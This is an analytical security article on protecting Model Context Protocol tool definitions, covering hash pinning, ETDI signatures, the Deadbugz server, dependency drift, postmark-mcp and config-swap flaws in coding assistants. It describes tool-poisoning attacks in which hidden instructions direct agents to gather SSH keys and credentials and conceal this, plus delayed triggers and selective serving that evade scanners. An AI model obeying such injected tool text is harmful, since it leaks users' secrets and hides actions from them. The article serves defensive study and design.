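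Rashidi first proposes that the approval view show the exact content the model receives. If a character is invisible, the client should display a mark for it or refuse the definition. The Trail of Bits proxy does something similar for terminal codes. During a review, it replaces the character that starts each code with the letters ESC, so the user can see the code and the terminal doesn't execute it.

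Marking invisible characters is safer than deleting them all because, as Graves warns, some are necessary for emoji and Indic scripts. The Model Context Protocol recommends only unaccented English letters, digits and a few punctuation marks for tool names, but sets no such limit for descriptions.

The second remedy is to pin the approved definition and ask the user again when it changes, but this works poorly without the first. Suppose a server adds an invisible instruction to a description the user has already approved. The digests differ, so the client asks for a new approval, but an ordinary dialog shows two versions that look identical. The user may well take this for a false alarm and approve the change.

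Rashidi also wants agents to get the user's confirmation before they accept a dangerous default value, even if the user has already approved the tool as a whole. This confirmation would help even when the value was in the tool's definition from the start, but the client needs some way to decide which values are dangerous.

The last proposal is to identify a tool by its server as well as its name, so that a malicious server's `read_file` can't take the place of the agent's own. Shared names are common among benign servers too. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers from two public registries and found 775 tools with colliding names. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers.

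To avoid name collisions, Claude Code already adds a unique identifier to each tool name, and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raises an error if two servers offer the same name. Model providers also reject requests with duplicate tool names, according to Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference*, a talk about the same survey. A malicious tool can therefore replace a trusted one unnoticed only if the client lets the second definition overwrite the first or sends the call to the wrong server. Rashidi showed that the borrowed names reach the client but did not show that an agent then calls the wrong tool.

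The Model Context Protocol specification requires less than Rashidi's proposal. Tool names should be unique within one server, and clients that combine several servers should tell duplicates apart, for instance with a prefix. The specification advises against using the name a server gives itself for this, because two servers can choose the same one. The client therefore has to assign its own label, such as the name of the server's entry in the user's configuration.

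A prefix ensures that a call goes to the server the model chose, but a malicious server can still influence that choice by describing its tool as the preferred way to read files. The model may then pick that tool by its correctly prefixed name.

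## ETDI: tool definitions signed and versioned by their provider

A client's own label for a server distinguishes two tools with the same name, but it doesn't show who wrote either definition. If a server claims that its document scanner comes from TrustedSoft Inc., the client can't check this, and a hash pin would only record the claim. In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, an extension to MCP that makes the check possible. The provider (the person or company that publishes a tool) signs each definition and gives it a version number.

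Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" to mean this kind of impersonation, which is not the term's usual meaning. Their claim that ETDI prevents tool poisoning therefore covers only the impersonation. A provider can still sign a definition that contains hidden instructions.

### From the provider's key to the user's approval

ETDI works as follows:

1. The provider generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to clients.
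2. The provider writes the definition, including the description, the input and output schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.
3. The provider signs the whole definition, and the server sends the signature with it.
4. Before showing the tool to the user or the model, the client verifies the signature with the public key of the provider that the definition names. If the signature is invalid or missing, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or block its use.
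5. The user approves the tool and its permissions. The client stores the tool's ID, version and permissions, and a hash of the definition.
6. When the server sends the definition again, the client verifies the signature and compares the version and hash with the stored ones.

Steps 5 and 6 amount to a local hash pin, so ETDI adds signatures and versions to pinning and does not replace it. The paper includes pseudo-code for the client, which treats definitions with a valid signature like this:

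| Definition received | Client's response |
|---|---|
| Unknown tool | asks the user to approve it |
| Same version, same hash | accepts it |
| Same version, different hash | logs tampering and asks the user again |
| Higher version | asks the user to approve the new version |
| Lower version | logs a warning and leaves the decision to the developer |

With a local pin alone, an honest update and an attacker's edit cause the same alert. An ETDI client can tell them apart if the attacker doesn't have the private key, because the edited text fails the signature check. The log message about tampering is misleading, because a definition that triggers it has already passed the signature check. Someone with the private key must have changed the text without changing the version number.

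The pseudo-code does not specify a byte form for the signed content, so a gateway that reorders the JSON fields could invalidate a legitimate signature unless both sides canonicalize the definition first. It also looks up earlier approvals by tool ID alone. If another provider with its own valid key uses the same ID and a higher version number, the user sees a request to approve an update to a familiar tool. Storing the provider's key with each approval would prevent this.

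The third detail is which edits need a new version. Bhatt and colleagues first require a new version for any change to the definition, but their security analysis mentions only changes to "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and the schema. A provider who followed the narrower rule could rewrite the description without changing the version number. The client would still detect the change by comparing hashes, if its developer kept that check.

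### An old definition with a valid signature

Suppose version 1.0.0 of the `list_files` definition contains an instruction for the model to include the project's configuration file with every call. Users point out that the file often contains passwords, so the provider removes that instruction and signs version 1.1.0. An attacker who controls a gateway between client and server has kept a copy of the old definition and sends it to a client that has already approved version 1.1.0.

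The attacker needs no key for this rollback because the provider signed version 1.0.0, and that signature stays valid after a newer version appears. In the pseudo-code, the branch for older versions logs a warning and then contains only a comment that the developer should decide whether to "allow, warn, or block". If the developer adds nothing, the program continues to its last step and stores the old version as the approved one without prompting the user.

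The table follows this client and one that remembers the highest version it has accepted.

| Definition received | Pseudo-code as written | Version stored | Client that remembers the highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0, first contact | asks the user | 1.0.0 | asks the user |
| 1.1.0 | asks the user | 1.1.0 | asks the user |
| 1.0.0, from the attacker | accepts it with a log entry | 1.0.0 | rejects it |
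| 1.1.0 again | asks the user, as for a new version | 1.1.0 | accepts it |

A malicious provider can exploit the same branch to deliver new text. After the user has approved version 1.1.0, the provider signs a poisoned definition as version 1.0.9, and the client accepts it without asking. A local pin would raise an alert on this rug pull because the digest differs.

The client should therefore reject lower versions and never overwrite the highest accepted number with a lower one. If a provider has to withdraw 1.1.0, it can republish the old text as 1.1.1. The client also has to compare each part of a version as a number. If it compared versions as text, it would put 1.10.0 before 1.9.0 and reject a legitimate update.

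A newly installed client has no record of higher versions, so it would offer the attacker's copy of 1.0.0 to the user as a new tool. An expiry date inside the signed definition would limit how long the attacker could use the old copy. But the provider would then have to re-sign every current definition regularly, which is hard to do while keeping the private key offline.

### The hash of the API contract

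Many tools pass their calls on to a backend service. Developers often describe such a service in an OpenAPI document, which lists its operations, the parameters they accept and the data they return. Bhatt and colleagues call this description the API contract, and a provider can include its hash in the signed tool definition.

Suppose `list_files` relies on a cloud storage service, and the service adds an option to share a folder with other people. The tool's description and input schema stay the same, so a pin on those fields still matches. But the contract's hash changes, so the provider has to put the new hash in the definition and sign it as a new version. The client then asks the user for approval.

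The user learns that the contract has changed but not how, so someone has to compare the old and new documents to find the sharing option. The hash also changes when the service adds an operation that the tool never uses, so a backend whose API changes often could produce many approval requests.

A more serious problem is that the provider computes this hash. A client can check it only if it can obtain the contract, and even a correct hash does not show that the running code follows the contract. The paper's example of a rug pull illustrates the problem. A tool called "Daily Wallpaper" changes the user's desktop picture. Weeks after approval, its provider alters the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matching files, but keeps the label "v1.0" to avoid a new approval.

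Such a provider would be unlikely to update the contract's hash voluntarily. The definition would stay the same, its signature would remain valid, and an ETDI client would detect no change. The contract hash is more useful within an honest organisation, where the team that maintains the tool may not know that the backend team has changed something.

The permission list alone does not stop the wallpaper tool either. Bhatt and colleagues compare it to phone permissions, but a phone's operating system blocks apps that exceed their permissions. An agent's host application would need a similar barrier, such as a sandbox that denies the tool access to the documents folder.

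### Signatures and local pins against the four attackers

| Attacker | Local pin | ETDI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server operator | alerts the user to later changes | also exposes false claims to be another provider |
| Someone with a compromised package or maintainer account | alerts the user to a changed definition | rejects a changed definition unless the attacker can also sign it |
| Someone on the network or with access to logs | alerts the user to changes after first contact | rejects altered definitions from the start, but needs the version rule against old ones |
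| Author of text that the model reads | no protection | no protection from the signature |

ETDI improves on pinning most clearly at first contact, when a pin has no earlier definition to compare with. In another scenario from the paper, an attacker copies the name, description and schema of a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner", along with the name of its provider, TrustedSoft Inc. The client sees two identical entries and may discard the genuine one as a duplicate. With ETDI, the copy fails because the attacker can't sign it as TrustedSoft.

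The attacker can still register a key under a similar company name. Whether that succeeds depends on the people who issue or list the keys, and on whether users read the name closely. A malicious operator can also sign under their own name, and a label such as "verified provider" might even make users less careful.

If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the protection depends on where the maintainer keeps the signing key. If the key is on a separate device, the attacker can publish a malicious package but cannot change the tool definition without failing verification. If the project's build system signs every release automatically, the attacker probably gets a valid signature. The new version then looks like an authorized update, and only the user's review can stop it. In either case, the attacker can change the tool's code without changing its definition.

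Signatures work best against an attacker who alters a tool definition on the network or in a shared gateway, because access to either does not give the attacker the provider's private key. They do not stop the same attacker from resending a tool call, because ETDI signs definitions and not individual messages.

Bhatt and colleagues propose a policy engine as a further layer of defense against calls that result from prompt injection. The engine receives each planned call with its target and context, such as the time or the user's department, and permits or denies it. It could also limit which tools may follow one another. This might stop an injected instruction to mail a private file, if someone has written a rule that covers it. Each evaluation delays the call, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that policies take expertise to write and debug.

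### An experiment with signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues published a modified Python library for MCP to show that their design is feasible, but their paper reports no measurements. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) tests signed tool definitions as one of three defences in a simulated MCP environment. Its check uses RSA signatures and does not include ETDI's versions or permissions.

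The researchers built their own search, email, file and database tools, and wrote a harmless and a malicious definition for each. They tested GPT-4, DeepSeek and Llama-3.5 with eight prompting styles in more than 1,800 runs. The attacks included poisoned definitions, definitions that changed after approval, and definitions that influenced how the model used another tool.

The comparison of the defences used only GPT-4 and covered only attacks with poisoned definitions. The block rate is the share of unsafe tool calls that the system stopped.

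| Defence | Block rate | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 4.83 s |
| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules for suspicious phrases | 51.5% | 5.47 s |
| Review by a second language model | 63.6% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 6.45 s |

Signing added 5.8 percentage points and 0.24 seconds, the smallest gain and the smallest delay of the three. The gain is hard to explain because a signature check gives the same result every time. It should have blocked all the malicious definitions if they lacked valid signatures, and none if they had them. The results table gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error, so variation in GPT-4's behaviour may account for the difference.

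This comparison also does not test the attack that signing suits best, a change made by someone without the key. Jamshidi and colleagues report block rates for definitions that changed after approval (73% for GPT-4, 64% for DeepSeek and 59% for Llama-3.5), but these figures do not isolate the effect of the signature. It is also unclear which defences were active in that set of results, where GPT-4 blocks 60% of calls under tool poisoning, compared with 41.2% without defences in the other comparison.

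The figures for harmless tools contradict each other. In one table, the models blocked 3% to 10% of harmless calls, while in another the block rate is 91% to 97%, with a comment that nearly all of them were blocked. The cause seems to be a formula that subtracts the block rate from one, which gives the share of harmless calls the models allowed.

The models are also dated. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these block rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The signature check doesn't depend on the model, and it should take far less than 0.24 seconds, since an ordinary processor verifies an RSA signature in less than a millisecond. In *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) sign a record of each tool call and report verification times of at most 9.4 milliseconds on small edge devices.

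The study better supports its authors' more modest conclusion that signing prevents tampering with a definition but does not detect hidden instructions in it.

### Distributing, replacing and revoking keys

The expensive part of ETDI is managing the keys. A client needs the right public key for every provider, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest three sources:

- The host application can include the keys. Its developer then decides which providers count as known, and a new provider may have to wait for the next release.
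- A registry can list them. Whoever runs or breaks into the registry can assign a well-known name to the wrong key.
- A public-key infrastructure can issue certificates, as it does for websites. Clients then have to trust the issuers and check the certificates' expiry and revocation.

If the client instead accepts whatever key the server sends with its first definition, it is again relying on trust on first use. Later signatures then show that the same keyholder is still signing, but not who the keyholder is.

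A second form of ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a standard for delegating access. An identity provider, a service that verifies accounts, issues a signed token for each tool. The client stores the keys of a few trusted identity providers instead of a key for each tool provider. This makes distribution and revocation easier, but a compromised identity provider can sign tokens for fake tools under many names. The paper suggests putting the tool's ID and version in the token, but these don't identify the exact text of the definition. The token would need to contain the definition's hash to be bound to that text.

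Providers also have to replace keys from time to time. A definition signed with an unfamiliar key looks like impersonation to a client, so the provider has to announce the new key through the registry or sign the new key with the old one, then re-sign its current definitions. The hash in the pseudo-code covers the content but not the signature, so an unchanged definition needs no new approval.

If a provider's signing key is stolen, clients have to learn quickly that it is no longer valid, because until they do, they will accept anything the thief signs. A date inside the definition doesn't separate the provider's signatures from the thief's, since the thief can backdate it. The safe response is to reject everything the key has signed, which disables legitimate tools until the provider signs them again with a new key. A client that can't reach the revocation service must either refuse tools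 or accept a key that may be stolen. Bhatt and colleagues recommend caching keys to reduce delays, but a cached key can stay in use after it is revoked.

A stolen signing key also complicates the rule against rollback. If the thief signs version 99.0.0 and a client accepts it, that client will later reject the provider's repaired version 1.2.0 as too old. When the client revokes the key, it must therefore also discard its version record and start a new one from the first definition signed with the replacement key.

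To make key theft less likely, Jamshidi and colleagues advise providers to use a different key for each environment, replace keys automatically and store them in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the private key. In the 2026 paper, they add that relying on only a few signing keys increases the damage when one is compromised. Using more keys limits that damage, but the provider then has more keys to distribute and replace.

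### Adoption in late 2026

A provider can sign tool definitions today, but only clients with additional software will check them, because the current MCP specification does not include ETDI's versions and signatures.

An early adopter whose client refuses unsigned tools loses access to honest servers that follow the ordinary specification. If the client only warns about unsigned tools, an attacker on the network can alter a signed definition and delete its signature, and the user will see the same warning that appears for many harmless tools. A sensible compromise is for the client to allow unsigned tools but remember which ones came with a signature, and refuse those if they later arrive without one. This protects a tool only after the client has received a signed definition of it, so a new user still needs another source, such as a registry, to learn that the definition should be signed.

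## Deadbugz: a server that turned malicious after a number of calls

A provider's signature does not protect against a malicious provider, who can sign harmless and malicious definitions alike. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a disclosure by the security company Pillar Security, describes an MCP server that had both kinds from the start. The server offered two ordinary text tools, counted each client's calls, and switched to malicious instructions after the third call.

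### How the server was meant to reach users

On the evening of 10 August 2026, someone using the GitHub account zellkernel opened 23 pull requests (proposed changes) to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen added a remote server called `productivity-suite` to a project's MCP configuration. Four configured the client to run a Python script from a hidden folder on the user's machine, and two proposed the server for a directory or list.

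Some clients read their MCP configuration from the project folder. If a maintainer had accepted one of the 17 requests, developers who downloaded the project could have found `productivity-suite` among its servers, apparently endorsed by the maintainer. The four requests with the script are harder to explain, because a line of configuration can start a script but can't put it on the machine. Fogel does not say how the file would have got there.

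There are no known victims. When Fogel checked, 19 of the pull requests were closed, four were open, and GitHub showed none as merged. Someone may still have used the server, since a maintainer can copy a change in by hand and anyone could have connected to the public address directly. The operator may know more, because the server's code has an option to report new connections, first calls and each activation of the trigger.

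### Which messages contained the malicious text

At first, the server's response to `tools/list` contained `format_text` and `summarize`, with ordinary descriptions, and both tools worked. The server kept a counter in memory for each client and increased it with every `tools/call`. Once the counter reached three, the server changed its responses to `tools/list` and `prompts/get`. A client uses `prompts/get` to fetch a prompt, which is ready-made text that the user or the client can select for the model.

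The new text instructed the agent to look for SSH keys, AWS credentials, shell history and Kubernetes configuration, and to hide the search from the user. Neither of the server's tools reads files, so the agent would have needed other tools to do this. Anything it then passed to `format_text` would have gone to the attacker's server.

Fogel's evidence comes from the server's source code and a test of the live server. The source code, which the zellkernel account had published, contains the trigger, the malicious tool descriptions and the malicious prompt. In the test, Pillar's researchers sent harmless requests. The server returned three normal results and then delivered the credential instructions through `prompts/get`, not in a tool result. Fogel does not report whether any agent followed the instructions.

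A hash pin would catch the `tools/list` part if the client checks every list it receives, because the first list after the third call contains different descriptions. The client needs no information about the counter.

A client receives the new descriptions only if it fetches the tool list again. The server declares the `listChanged` capability, so a compatible client may do so mid-session. A client that ignores change notifications, as Cursor's command-line version reportedly does, would have kept the harmless descriptions until its next session. This is not reliable protection, because the next session might begin with the malicious list. That depends on how the server recognises a returning client, which Fogel does not specify.

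The adapter that creates new pins for every session can detect the change if the counter restarts with each session, because the change then always happens after the adapter has pinned the harmless text. If the server keeps each client's count across sessions, the adapter may pin the malicious text.

A pin on tool definitions does not cover the response to `prompts/get`. Prompts are also harder to pin, because the client can send arguments that the server inserts into the text. A code review prompt, for example, returns different text for each piece of code, so its digest changes even when there is no attack. A proxy could pin the prompts that take no arguments and send the rest to a program that looks for injected instructions, as the Trail of Bits proxy can do with tool results.

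Other servers have put instructions in both places. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026), a scan of published MCP servers by a security company, describes a marketing-analytics server with a logging component. The component's tool description contained an instruction to log substantive exchanges and not mention it to the user, and a prompt contained a longer version. The log held only the model's summaries and metrics and stayed on the user's machine, so the server was far milder than Deadbugz. But someone who reviewed only the tool descriptions would have missed the longer text. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, a study with 114 malicious test servers, describes existing defences as less effective against attacks that combine several components of a server.

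### Selective serving

Deadbugz broke the MCP rule that a server's tools must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A client can't easily prove such a violation, because an honest operator might release an update at the same moment. The client could fetch the tool list again over a second connection. Getting the old descriptions there would be suspicious, because the server would be giving out two versions at once, but an honest service halfway through an upgrade can do the same. A malicious server that recognises the user would send the new text on both connections, so this check would miss it.

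The two versions also defeat a scanner that has its own connection. Fogel interprets the three-call threshold as a way to evade researchers, since a short inspection would end before reaching it. This is what happens if a scanner pins the tools and later checks them again:

| Event | Descriptions the server sends | Result of a hash comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner lists the tools and stores their digests | harmless | none yet |
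| The user's client lists the tools | harmless | match |
| The agent makes three calls and the client lists the tools again | malicious | mismatch, if the client compares |
| The scanner lists the tools again that night | harmless | match |

The scanner never calls a tool, so its call count stays at zero and it would report no change even if it ran every minute. The server doesn't have to detect the scanner to evade it.

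A scanner could make a few test calls. Three would have been enough to trigger Deadbugz, but another attacker could set the threshold to 50 or choose a random number for each client. Test calls are also a bad idea for tools that send email or delete files.

Deadbugz used call count to decide which text to send, and it seems to be the only documented campaign of this kind against MCP users so far. A server could instead wait until a certain date, or until a week after a client first connects. It could also check the access token, network address or client software name, and send malicious definitions only to the employees of one company. Selecting by time or identity would take only a few more lines of code.

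Delayed activation was known before Deadbugz. Fogel recounts that Invariant Labs demonstrated in April 2025 how a harmless tool could later change its description and get an agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker.

A server that targets clients by identity is harder for a client-side pin to catch than Deadbugz, which turned malicious after a number of calls. The targeted client receives the malicious definition at first contact and may pin it as the baseline.

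A scanner can still help by supplying the baseline. A security team can review the definitions that its scanner received and give their digests to every client. A targeted client then finds the mismatch as soon as it compares its own copy with the reviewed digest. The pins that DataStax keeps in a project's repository could work this way, but the comparison has to use the copy that is about to go to the model. An automatic check in the repository that fetches the definitions over its own connection can miss a targeted change, just as the scanner can.

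Shared baselines cause some false alarms. Users with different permissions may see different tools, so the client should compare individual tools rather than a digest of the whole list. It also has to send any unreviewed tool to the team for review. A description that includes the user's name or project would fail the comparison for nearly everyone.

Reading the source code can also reveal a delayed trigger. A scanner that connects to a server gets only the text the server sends it, while someone reading the code can see the text sent before and after the trigger, and the condition that switches between them. Deadbugz's trigger was easy to find this way because it was in a public repository, but the operator of a remote server can publish one version and run another. Island, which scanned 33,563 published server builds without running them, also found 32 with code that appears to fetch and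 execute remote content. This pattern doesn't prove malice, as Island stresses, but it does mean that the published code doesn't contain everything the server may run.

Even without writing server logic, attackers can make a scanner examine something other than what a user installs. *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief*, a report on a malware outbreak by the security company Ox Security, describes an entry in the official MCP registry that linked to a GitHub repository with malicious content and to a clean Python package, in which an automated scan would have found nothing.

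Selective serving also complicates the investigation, because an investigator who connects with a new client will probably see the harmless descriptions. Fogel therefore advises organisations to preserve the client's logs before cleaning up an affected machine, and to look closely at what the agent did after the third call. The logs need the full text of each definition, not only its digest.

### Malicious from the first version

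Deadbugz began with harmless definitions, so a pin had a harmless version to compare later ones against, but many malicious components are apparently malicious from the start. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. These came from the package registries npm and PyPI, MCP servers, and agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. According to the article, 82% were malicious in their first observed version.

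This presumably means 82% of the components that Ox Security flagged as malicious, since it can't mean 82% of everything the company examined. The article does not give the population or specify whether it includes all four sources, so quoting the number as a measured rate for MCP servers would be a mistake.

If it roughly holds for them, trust on first use would offer little protection, because 82 out of 100 malicious servers would have no clean version to use as the baseline. The other 18 would have started clean, but a pin could help only users who approved the server before it changed, and only if the change was in the definition. In the same survey, prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the flagged MCP servers, so most of the flagged servers had other problems, which a definition pin may not detect.

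There are reasons not to treat the 18 as a precise limit:

- The first version that Ox Security observed may not be the first one published. A server that turned malicious in June would already have been malicious when the survey began in July.
- A server can contain malicious code from its first version and still send harmless definitions at first. Deadbugz had its malicious text built in. An analyst who reads the code could count it among the 82, yet a client-side pin would catch the later change to its tool descriptions.
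- A scanner that stops before a trigger fires may not flag the server, which would then be missing from the survey's malicious components altogether.

The share of components is also a poor guide to how many people each one reaches. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who cloned agent skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. That figure is for skills rather than MCP servers, and it doesn't measure how many people were harmed, but an attacker who starts with a working, harmless product has time to gain users before the change. The minority that starts out harmless could therefore cause much of the damage.

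According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security also found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure their publisher controlled, though the article's wording doesn't make clear whether this covers all the servers surveyed or only the flagged ones. Many honest companies host their own servers, so the figure does not mean that 67% were malicious.

Nobody outside can check which code such a server is running. Its operator can answer each request differently and leave no copy of the malicious version in any package registry. A pin still works on the definitions the client receives, and is one of the few checks available to someone who can't inspect the server.

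A server's operator can also change while its address stays the same. An earlier Ox Security report, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, examined 5,095 hostnames from three public MCP registries. More than 2% no longer led to a server, and some were for sale. A buyer could set up a malicious server at the old address and get a valid TLS certificate for it. A returning user who had pinned the old definitions would get an alert if the buyer changed one, but a new user would pin whatever the buyer served.

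When the first definition is malicious, the user has to notice the instruction before approving it, which is difficult if the text is invisible in the approval dialog. If the user misses it, the remaining defence is to restrict what the agent can do. Fogel recommends enforcing a policy on sensitive file reads, credential access and outbound email, whatever a tool's description asks for. Such a policy only helps if the permissions it grants are narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an Ox Security test of Claude Code with the older model Haiku 3.5. A malicious server asked for access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for a sensitive file and got it without another prompt. Anthropic responded that the permission works as documented. A permission limited to the first file, or to one project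 folder without secrets in it, would have stopped the second request.

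## Unchanged tool definitions over changed code

The Deadbugz server had to send new tool descriptions to steer the agent, which gave the client a change to detect. A server can also change its behavior without changing its tool definitions, and pinning those definitions then raises no alert.

The code behind a tool definition can change even after an administrator has fixed the server's version. The network security company Corelight found this in its own lab and reported it in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a server that was configured to use a single release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages a program needs) in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

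### How the launcher bypassed the lock file

The coding assistants in Corelight's lab started their servers with uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it from one line of configuration. That line named an exact release, so the server's own package stayed the same. But a package usually lists the libraries it needs without containing them, and the list often gives a range of versions:

```
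mcp[cli]>=1.12.3
```

This entry accepts version 1.12.3 of the MCP library or anything newer. A developer can pin the versions with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, including the dependencies' own dependencies. Some lock files also contain hashes of the permitted packages, as Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains.

One server in Corelight's lab had a lock file with hashes, but uvx didn't use it. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose versions of about 60 dependencies from the public Python Package Index (PyPI), using the version ranges in the package.

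The example entry comes from a server for the proof assistant Lean. The server stopped working in August 2025 after uvx updated the server's dependencies. Nawrocki and Dressler (2025) discussed the repair on the Lean community's chat. Dressler replaced `>=` with `==`, which pins the MCP library's version but not necessarily the versions of the packages it depends on.

Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* recommends adding the version number to the launch command and calls this a ten-second fix. The pin stops the server's own package from updating unannounced, but the package's dependencies can still change, as happened with Corelight's server, which already had such a pin.

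uvx doesn't rebuild the environment at every start. One assistant started a server 162 times in a week, mostly from a cached copy, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one for every two days. A hijacked package may be online for only a few hours. If it is online for six hours and a machine rebuilds every 48, the machine has roughly a one-in-eight chance of installing it, provided the version falls within the accepted range. A narrow range is little help, since the attackers in the npm hijackings that Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* discusses published small patch releases, which even a strict range usually accepts.

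Corelight reported drift, not an attack, but a malicious dependency would have had a lot of access. In one week, the servers on that workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

### Freezing the packages

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The 35 are not a random sample, so the share may differ among MCP servers in general.

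To stop the drift, Corelight froze five servers. It tied each one to a specific commit (a saved state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed program directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, the assistants started the five servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. A match is expected when nothing can install a package, so the test mainly confirms that Corelight had found every route for updates. Two weeks is also weak evidence of how well a team would keep the servers frozen over a year.

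Freezing also keeps out security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, some of them security-sensitive, were already older than the versions uvx would have installed. James Lagermann, who led the work, runs a nightly vulnerability check on the servers he maintains and updates any affected server the next morning. Without that routine, a team that freezes its servers reduces the risk of installing a hijacked new release but increases the risk of running an old one with a known flaw.

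Sometimes there is no fixed version to upgrade to. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs on deprecated servers that agents still install, usually because the package name was in the model's training data. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in reference servers published by Anthropic and archived by their maintainers in May 2025. The worst flaw, in a server that controls a web browser, lets a prompt injection run any command on the user's machine.

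The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. A launcher may download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of users. The four flaws have no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that vulnerability scanners look up, so a nightly scan could miss them. Hash pinning wouldn't reveal them either, because every hash of such a server would match indefinitely.

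### One added line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi disclosed a malicious change of this kind. The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing email.

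The agent had no way to notice the hidden recipient, because the server added it after the model had supplied a recipient, a subject and a text, and then returned the usual report of success. In its timeline of the attack, Koi lists the BCC line for version 1.0.16 and then writes "Nothing else changes." If that is right, the tool definitions were unchanged and a pin on them would have matched, although Koi doesn't compare the definitions separately.

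A version pin would have protected people who already had 1.0.15, as long as they read the code before updating. If only one line differed, comparing the two versions would have shown it immediately. Someone who first installed the package at 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept sending the emails.

Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations were affected is a guess. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads belong to active users and that each user is a separate organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also presents the package as a tool that developers relied on daily, but Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates its first publication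 to 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, hardly anyone had time to build much trust in it.

### Approvals that stay valid when the command changes

A client starts a local server by running a command from a configuration file. Teams often keep this file in the project's repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the command. The client asks the user before it first runs the server, but whether it asks again depends on what it stored.

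The coding tool Cursor tied a user's approval of a server only to the server's name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed how an attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a server with a harmless command, wait until a colleague approved it, and then change the command while keeping the name. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt each time the colleague opened the project. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, according to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*.

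Charikov and his colleagues at Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The researchers tested the new version and found that any change to the configuration now requires approval, even an added space. Cursor could avoid needless prompts for added spaces by canonicalizing the file first, but its current rule is more cautious.

Pinning tool definitions comes too late to stop this attack, because the client can only fetch the definitions after the program has started. By then the attacker's code is already running with the user's permissions. That code could also start the original server and forward its messages, so that the definitions would still match the pin.

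Claude Code had the same weakness in versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63, according to Belt, in *MCP Config Swap*. For an approved server called `helper`, it stored this:

```json
{ "enabledMcpjsonServers": ["helper"] }
```

The first prompt showed the command and arguments, but later sessions compared only the name. Belt proposes storing a hash of the command, arguments, environment variables, web address and connection type, and prompting again if the hash changes. Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability, reasoning that anyone who can change a project's configuration already has considerable trust within that project.

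That reasoning is harder to apply to the case in Kev Breen's *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Immersive Labs, August 2026). The attacker needs no write access, because anyone can open a pull request on a public project. A maintainer who trusted the project folder months ago switches to the pull request's branch to review it and opens Claude Code. The branch contains a configuration file with a new server, and Claude Code runs that server's command to list its tools before the maintainer has typed anything.

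Trust in the folder was enough here, without a name match, since the maintainer had never approved a server of that name. In the versions Belt examined, an unfamiliar name led to a prompt unless the user had enabled all project servers. The two reports therefore describe different behaviour, and neither explains the difference.

Anthropic replied to Breen that Claude Code was "working as designed". In its view, trust in a folder covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into it, including other branches. It compared this with VS Code's Workspace Trust, which also doesn't ask again after a branch switch. Breen accepts the comparison but argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch a stranger proposes for it, especially when opening the agent is enough to run code.

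The comparison with VS Code is also incomplete. According to the VS Code documentation quoted in Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, users must confirm an MCP server again after its configuration changes. VS Code therefore has a second check for the files in dispute.

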